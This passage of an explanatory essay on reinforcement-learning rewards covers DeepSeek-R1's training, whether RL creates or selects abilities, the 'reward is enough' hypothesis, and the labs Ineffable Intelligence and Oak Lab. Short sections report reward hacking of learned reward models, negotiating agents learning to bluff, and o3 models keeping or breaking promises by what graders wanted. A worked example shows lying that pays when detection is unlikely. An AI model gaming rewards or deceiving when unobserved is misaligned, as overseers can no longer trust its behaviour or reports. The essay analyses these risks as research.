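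| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | After sparse reward | After step-by-step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Trained to avoid the correct answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The third version never gave the right answer, but its average step-by-step reward climbed to about 0.6. That is the reward for answering 118, so it may have learned everything except the last step. The first row also shows that there is no universal threshold, since a starting rate of 3.5% was enough for a sparse reward to teach the quotation, but 3.9% was not enough for the maths problem.

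The researchers trained and tested the model on a single problem, so despite the rise to 92.2%, it may have learned little that would help with another equation. They also built the reward from a known solution and anticipated the most likely wrong answer. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that this idealised setting allowed them to write such an accurate reward. To write rewards this way for thousands of problems, a designer would need to solve them all first.

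They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model. But the models that learned it started at 0.48% and 3.9%, and every model that started at 0.00% stayed there.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek used sparse, hand-written rewards on a much larger scale. Guo, Yang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). The reward had two equally weighted parts. One checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran the model's code against tests. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning and answer between the required markers. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training,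 as happened with the process rewards described earlier.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, GRPO, compared each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If two of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, each correct answer gets a value of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all 16 answers get the same reward, as when all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

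On the 2024 AIME, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score. The model also began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternative approaches, although none of these behaviors was directly rewarded.

The starting rate of 15.6% was already high for this purpose, since it gives a group of 16 answers a 93% chance of containing at least one correct one. A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. It says this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then identify and improve. DeepSeek's description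 of the method as pure reinforcement learning therefore applies only to the training that came after the model had learned from this text.

### What R1 needed besides correct answers

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and at answering general questions. Its reward depended on correct answers and formatting, so training didn't reward it for making its reasoning easy to follow.

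To build the more usable DeepSeek-R1, the researchers went back to the base model and first trained it on thousands of readable solutions. To produce these, they collected R1-Zero's correct answers and had people rewrite some in a natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

Reinforcement learning followed, with an extra reward for keeping to one language:

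language reward = words in the target language / all words

This hand-designed measure is as simple as counting English words in an email. It made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The model could not do well by repeating one English word, because it also had to get the answer right.

The researchers then trained the model on further examples, including ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. This round added a helpfulness reward learned from 66,000 pairs of responses that another DeepSeek model had compared, and a safety reward learned from 106,000 labelled responses.

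| Stage | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Difficult requests (Arena-Hard) | Maths (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Base model after readable examples | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| After more examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| Finished R1 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

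The first reinforcement learning stage raised maths scores by 15 points but did little for general requests, which improved most with the readable examples and the learned rewards. The last jump on Arena-Hard may be partly misleading, because the model that compared responses for the helpfulness reward used Arena-Hard's own judging instructions.

### Creating abilities or selecting them

Guo and colleagues believe that reinforcement learning led R1-Zero to develop new ways of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such training mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

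They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The choice of k can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

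Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems. On one test, the base model had answered 25 very hard questions correctly at least once, and it had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did let models solve problems beyond the base model's range.

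In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers a model gives. When an update makes a rare wrong answer less likely, it raises the scores of the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer gains the most, whether or not it is correct. The researchers alternated ordinary reinforcement learning with a stage that trained the model on its own less likely answers. On one set of competition problems, this raised a small model's pass@128 by ten points over ordinary reinforcement learning, to 63.3%.

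Experiments with meaningless rewards also suggest that much of the improvement comes from selection. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random numbers as rewards. Its maths scores could still rise when it trained on 100 maths prompts, but with 10,000 varied prompts it improved very little on one maths test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong leaning towards mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32% on school maths problems after training with random rewards on 100 maths prompts. Random numbers can't teach mathematics, so Qwen's gains presumably came from strengthening answers it was already likely to give.

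Clay and colleagues' step-by-step reward raised success on the AIME problem from 3.9% to 92.2%. They present this as evidence against Yue and colleagues, but a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it had the ability from the start. The experiment is better evidence that a denser reward can make a rare ability reliable where a sparse one fails.

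Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, extended the range of problems that models could solve. They let a model attempt each problem up to 256 times, then chose ten problems it could barely solve and ten just out of reach. They trained the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this process three times. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. However, the teacher supplied the missing solutions, so this result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

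Another response is to reward a model for the best of several attempts, so that training is less likely to discourage unusual approaches. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*. Their method improved pass@256 by 5.2% on one model and 2.4% on another, compared with an earlier method of the same kind.

The distinction between creating an ability and selecting one is partly a matter of degree. Yue and colleagues point out that even a random typist would write a correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts. An ability that appears once in a million attempts would look absent in a test of 256 attempts, then look new if training made it common. Ana receives only one reply, so making a rare good reply common is as useful to her as inventing it.

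Their evidence also comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and training runs from early 2025 or before. Cai and colleagues mention other studies in which longer, carefully controlled training did expand what a model could solve. Machine Learning at Scale's *The RL Training Recipe* suggests that the two sides tested different kinds of tasks. Studies that found no new abilities used tasks that the models' training text already covered, while those that found gains used artificial tasks that the text covered little.

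### Preparing a model for a sparse reward

If a base model almost never solves a problem, training with a sparse reward needs help to get started. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) provide this help in a separate stage before ordinary reinforcement learning. They collected hard maths problems with written solutions and kept those the base model had failed to solve in 64 attempts.

The model attempts each problem without seeing the solution. A judge that can see the solution then scores the attempt from 1 to 5 for progress. In the main experiments, the judge is a copy of the same base model. The reward is this score rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This works because comparing an attempt with a correct solution is often easier than finding one. The researchers tell the judge to verify only what the attempt contains and not to fill in missing steps.

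In a second version, the judge scores the attempt after each section, and the model learns from the changes:

A_t = s_t − s_{t−1}

Here s_t is the score after section t. If the scores after three sections are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the second section's value is 0.25 and the third's is −0.25. The first section's value is its score minus the final score, which is 0 here, so all the sections' values add up to zero. This resembles a potential-based reward, because the model can't gain by making progress and then undoing it.

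After 230 steps of this preparation, Xiang and colleagues trained the model for 500 steps with a reward only for correct final answers. They report that it solved more problems, both in single attempts and over repeated attempts, than models prepared by copying the solutions, by sparse rewards or by learning from a version of themselves that could see the solutions. It also checked and corrected its own work more than the base model did.

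The method uses a hint early and finishes on the real reward, as Christiano advises, so it can tolerate some mistakes by the judge. But someone still has to supply the written solutions. Using the method for email would require a collection of good replies and a judge that can recognise when a different reply is equally good.

### When a program can't check the answer

The successes with maths and code depend on automatic checks. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts these tasks, whose answers a program can verify, with matching people's reading preferences, which are subjective. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

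Guo and colleagues say that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that extending pure reinforcement learning to them remains an open problem. They used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

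Progress on open-ended tasks is also harder to measure. R1's scores on general requests rose sharply, but they depend on judgements about which response is better, while AIME answers are right or wrong regardless of who marks them.

A program can check the day and the link in Ana's email, but not the tone. Because a base model has already learned from human text, its emails earn her approval often enough for it to learn from her verdicts. But she still has to judge each email, and R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step.

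## Whether reward alone could produce language and social behaviour

R1 and the other models in the previous section all learned from human text before they received any reward. Some leading researchers in reinforcement learning consider that step optional. They argue that an agent pursuing an ordinary goal in a rich enough world would learn to speak and to get along with others because both would help it reach that goal. If they are right, nobody would need to measure the quality of emails in order to reward good ones.

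### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known statement of this view, proposes that the pursuit of reward could account for intelligence as a whole, including skills such as language, without a separate goal for each skill. Its four authors all worked at DeepMind and include David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning.

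Silver and colleagues claim that an agent could learn language and social behaviour from a reward for something else. This goes further than claiming that rewarding grammatical sentences produces grammatical sentences. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it has to recognise pebbles, find beaches and understand tides. It would collect even more if it persuaded people to help.

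Silver and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language. An agent that understands a warning of danger avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" gets a dog to bring it things. Other agents are part of the environment, and an agent that can anticipate and influence them usually earns more reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the success of models that predict text, but they doubt that prediction is enough, because speakers such as salespeople choose words for their effect on the listener, and because no collection of text covers every new disease or every rival's new grievance.

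If they are right, the argument's third and fourth premises are much weaker. The pebble collector would write politely to Ana because rude requests bring fewer pebbles, and its designers would never need a formula for politeness.

### Worth learning and possible to learn

The hypothesis is mainly about what the best behaviour would include. Suppose the agent collects 100 pebbles a day alone, and a clear request to its neighbours would bring in 900 more. Every optimal policy then includes the request. But if writing a message takes as long as picking up one pebble, trying is worthwhile only when the message has at least a 1-in-900 chance of working. A beginner that strings 20 random tokens together has a far smaller chance, so it learns not to send messages, much as the self-driving car learned to stay parked.

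A defender could reply that a rich environment also rewards partial progress. Feedback after every token would have cut the search for a good email to at most a million guesses, and parents give similar feedback when they hand a child the milk after hearing "mi". Ana gives no such feedback, because she rejects all gibberish equally.

Silver and colleagues treat learning as a separate question. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will develop sophisticated intelligence in practice, but they offer no theoretical guarantee of how much experience this would take. They describe reward as feedback on progress that can arrive at every step, and write that over long streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible." The pebble reward gives an agent this feedback when it collects pebbles, but gives it none when a badly worded request nearly works.

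They answer the objection that a reward carries too little information by saying that the agent has other signals to learn from. It can estimate the value of each state, predict what it will observe next and watch other agents. Its environment may contain teachers and libraries, and its designers may build in some knowledge. A person may also supply the reward by giving a thumbs-up.

"Reward is enough" therefore allows an agent to learn from more than the reward. An agent that learned English by listening to people while it looked for pebbles would confirm the hypothesis. It would also fit the conclusion of the argument against sparse rewards, because it would have learned from people as well as from the reward. The two positions differ on whether language needs its own training objective, and much less on whether an agent needs information from people.

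Watching people also affects behaviour less directly than training on text does. A base model uses the same operation to predict the next word and to write it, so learning to predict what people write changes what it writes. An agent that watches someone queue for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream. It will join the queue if it is already rewarded for getting ice cream. To pick up Ana's manners by observation, it would need a reason to behave as she does.

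### One number for several aims

Other reinforcement learning researchers object to the assumption that a reward is a single number. People want several things at once, and a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. Suppose Ana could receive one of three replies:

| Reply | Usefulness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Complete but curt | 10 | 0 |
| Friendly but empty | 0 | 10 |
| Fairly good at both | 4 | 4 |

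If usefulness has weight w and warmth has weight 1 − w, the replies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third, even if Ana prefers it. The problem in this example comes from adding the scores. A single number can still represent Ana's preference, since multiplying the scores gives 0, 0 and 16.

Strict priorities are harder to represent. If no gain in kindness can justify any loss of honesty, and both vary continuously, no single number can represent the ranking. A single number does work if both are measured in whole points and kindness runs from 0 to 10, because each point of honesty can then count as 11 points of kindness.

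The critics also point out that an agent that sees only the total score must relearn when priorities change. An agent with separate scores for usefulness and warmth could adjust at once if Ana left the company and became a client. The critics accept that a single reward can lead agents to develop and use language, but they doubt it would produce subtler uses, such as persuading someone without losing their trust. An agent that weighs rewards far enough into the future might learn even that, since losing Ana's trust would also mean losing her future help.

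### What evolution shows

People are the obvious evidence that a simple criterion can produce language. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one reward signal that may have driven the emergence of natural intelligence. This signal is very crude, with roughly one number per lifetime and no information about grammar or manners.

In almost any population, some individuals leave more offspring than others, so natural selection nearly always has a difference to act on. Reproductive success is therefore not a sparse reward in the sense that hinders reinforcement learning. Evolution resembles AlphaZero's games against itself in this respect, because in both, competitors of similar ability keep the outcomes varied.

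Evolution also had an enormous number of trials, but still too few for blind guessing. If 10³¹ microbes, more than the Earth probably holds, had each divided once an hour for four billion years, that would make about 3.5 × 10⁴⁴ trials. The random typist needs 10⁶⁴ attempts to write one acceptable reply. Evolution succeeded by building on small improvements that each had to be useful at the time, or at least do little harm. Success was far from guaranteed, since as far as anyone knows, only one surviving species has a full human-like language.

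Evolution has given people innate rewards, such as relief from hunger and pleasure in company, which arrive within seconds. A child could not learn to talk if the only reward were reproductive success, because that reward would come decades later.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg formalised this difference in a 2010 paper on the evolution of rewards. They separated fitness, F, which scores a whole life, from the reward r that an agent learns from while it lives. The best reward is

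r* = argmax_r E[F(h) | the agent learns from r]

where h is the agent's life history. In one of their simulations, agents lived in a small room with boxes that contained food only in the second half of their lives. The researchers tried many reward functions and looked for those that led to the most eating. The best ones also paid for opening boxes, so the agents practised while the boxes were still empty. The food-and-water world that Booth and colleagues gave their experts comes from the same line of research. In that world, a reward for quenching thirst can help an agent whose fitness depends only on hunger.

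These evolved rewards are shaping rewards that a search has tested over whole lifetimes. They show that a good intermediate reward can exist even if a human designer would not have thought of it. But the search has to run a complete lifetime of learning to score each candidate, which takes little compute for a small room with boxes and a great deal if each lifetime has to be long enough to learn a language.

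### What children start with

A child learns to talk in a few years, without billions of generations of practice. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the human brain is a reinforcement learner in a broad sense, with a reward function made up of innate drives that mainly involve the hypothalamus and brainstem. He acknowledges that neuroscientists dispute this description, partly because they disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning.

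If Byrnes is right, children learn language and manners from reward. However, their reward is not sparse, and they are not born with empty minds. A baby enjoys attention from the start, its caregivers respond to half-formed words, and it hears fluent speakers every day.

Children hear far less language than large language models are trained on. If a child hears 100 million words by its early teens, DeepSeek's base model learned from roughly 148,000 times as many tokens. Learning a language therefore doesn't require trillions of words, although it may require a brain that is already well prepared to learn one.

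In the late 1970s and 1980s, deaf children at new schools in Nicaragua, who shared no sign language, developed one among themselves. Younger children who joined them made its grammar richer. This is probably the best natural evidence for the reward-is-enough hypothesis, since the children didn't need existing sentences to learn from. But they had human brains, a strong wish to communicate and classmates who shared that wish.

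Readers of Byrnes's essay raised a similar point about driving. Byrnes notes that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction, while companies have spent many years and billions of dollars teaching computers to do it. The readers replied that evolution had already prepared the learner's eyes and muscles, that most learners have watched people drive since childhood, and that engineers have spent a century fitting roads to human abilities. Languages may likewise have adapted to children over a very long time, because each generation passes on only what children can learn.

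### Codes that agents invent

Experiments with artificial agents give more direct evidence. In the 2017 paper *Natural Language Does Not Emerge "Naturally" in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Satwik Kottur and colleagues had two neural networks play a guessing game. One network saw one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. The other had to report two of these properties after a short exchange of symbols, and both received a reward if the report was right.

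The networks learned to play well, but with a large vocabulary they tended to use a separate symbol for each whole object. Such a code is little help in describing a new combination of familiar properties. The networks developed something more like human language, with separate symbols for colours and shapes, only after the researchers restricted the vocabulary and removed the answering network's memory of earlier turns.

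Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook started with human language in *Deal or No Deal?*, also from 2017. Their networks learned from several thousand human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then practised negotiating for a reward based on the value of the final deal. When both negotiators kept learning from this reward, their wording drifted from English. The researchers prevented this by keeping one negotiator fixed and mixing in training on the human conversations.

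The drift happens because agents earn the same reward for any assignment of words to meanings that they share. Four symbols can be assigned to four colours in 4! = 24 ways, and 20 words to 20 meanings in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Rewarding agents for a good deal gives them no reason to choose the English assignment. An English-speaking listener would give them one, because they would have to use English to be understood. But learning from human listeners takes a lot of those people's time, and a network that imitates them gets its English from human text rather than from reward.

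The same experiment provides some evidence for the hypothesis about social skill. The negotiators learned to pretend to want an item that was worthless to them so that giving it up later would look like a concession. Nobody had rewarded this tactic directly. Silver and colleagues list bluffing among the skills they expect reward to produce in a world with other agents, but bluffing wouldn't make Ana trust the agent.

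### Recent attempts to start from scratch

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) tested whether a language model could learn from successful communication, as a child might. The researchers expected reinforcement learning to work poorly on a randomly initialised model, so they first trained the model to predict the next word for several passes through the data. They then alternated this training with a game that rewarded the model for communicating information in a summary. To give the model the best chance of raising its reward, they removed limits on its messages that they had used elsewhere.

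The reward did not rise in any of the four runs, and the model soon produced nonsense. The researchers had already checked that the reward was a feasible signal, so in their next experiment they gave the learner a better start. Four runs don't prove that the approach is impossible, and a summarising game is a much less rich environment than the one Silver and colleagues have in mind. But the model failed even though it had some training on text, which an agent learning from reward alone would lack.

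Others want to change the early training of large models. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) points out that ordinary text often gives a problem and its answer but leaves out the steps between them. In the alternative it defines, reward-based pretraining, a model maximises its expected total reward from the beginning instead of learning to predict a large body of text. The definition allows rewards for partial outputs, which would make rewards less sparse, but somebody still has to decide what to reward.

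### Skilled but indifferent agents

An agent could learn to talk and negotiate for reward and still have no concern for the people it talks to. The pebble collector is polite to Ana because she helps it find pebbles. If insulting her got it more pebbles, it would learn to insult her. It could still meet the modest standard of competence used here, which concerns only behaviour, but it would treat people well only as long as doing so increased its reward.

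Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with two rules that sound different: a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same rule, because the agent loses points only for the lies that someone detects. If a lie gains g points, the penalty is c and the chance of detection is q, lying pays whenever

g > qc

If a lie earns an agent 1 point, with a 10-point penalty if detected and a 5% chance of detection, the agent gains an average of 0.5 points per lie. Raising the penalty to 30 points turns this into an average loss of 0.5 points. But an agent that learns to cut the risk of detection to 1% gains an average of 0.7 points per lie even with the larger penalty. The o3 models that kept or broke promises according to what they thought their grader wanted showed a similar dependence on reward.

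People are sometimes honest or kind even when nobody will find out. Byrnes believes that something in the brain's reward function sometimes leads to compassion and respect for norms, and has spent years trying to work out what it is. One hypothesis is that people get a small reward from imagining that someone they admire would approve of them. A rule that scores only outward behaviour can't reproduce this reward, because it depends on what the person is thinking.

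Byrnes considers the right reward function for a powerful agent an open question and argues that it needs its own field of research. He says a typical textbook has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and some 300 pages on how to maximise it. Others doubt that a better reward would be enough, and suggest that people care about the world partly because much of the learning had already happened through evolution and culture. An artificial agent may therefore also have to inherit such concern, for instance by imitating people.

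### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Byrnes expects researchers to return to agents that learn mainly from reward, and Silver and Sutton have each started a company to build them. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that Silver's London-based company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning and raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

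Ineffable Intelligence's plan is close to a direct test of the hypothesis. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that learns entirely from the consequences of its own actions, without pretraining or imitation, and say it could rediscover language, science and mathematics. Both work for Sequoia, which has invested in the company, so they are describing an ambition in which they have a financial interest.

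Ineffable Intelligence had published no papers, benchmarks or demonstrations when FutureSearch published *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. FutureSearch's median forecast for the company's first public result is November 2027. It gives a 51% chance that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments and a 15% chance that it will come from mathematics. Silver has said that generative language and code are already "in good hands" elsewhere. A first success in a game would add to existing evidence but leave open whether reward alone could produce language.

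Sutton announced Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, the lab eventually wants to build a trillion-parameter agent that keeps learning and planning as events unfold, while using only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain.

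Oak Lab's main complaint about language models is that they stop learning once training ends. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They also call synthetic data a big mistake. This separates them from Ineffable, whose agent is supposed to learn in a world built for that purpose.

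Sutton has also outlined an architecture called OaK that is relevant to the problem of sparse rewards. The agent would invent new features of its situation, rank them by usefulness and set itself a smaller problem for each of the best ones. It would then learn to solve these problems and use the solutions to plan. If this worked, the agent would produce its own intermediate goals, so a designer would not have to write them. Sutton says that parts of the design still need reliable methods for continual deep learning, and that for at least one part there are many ideas but no specific proposal.
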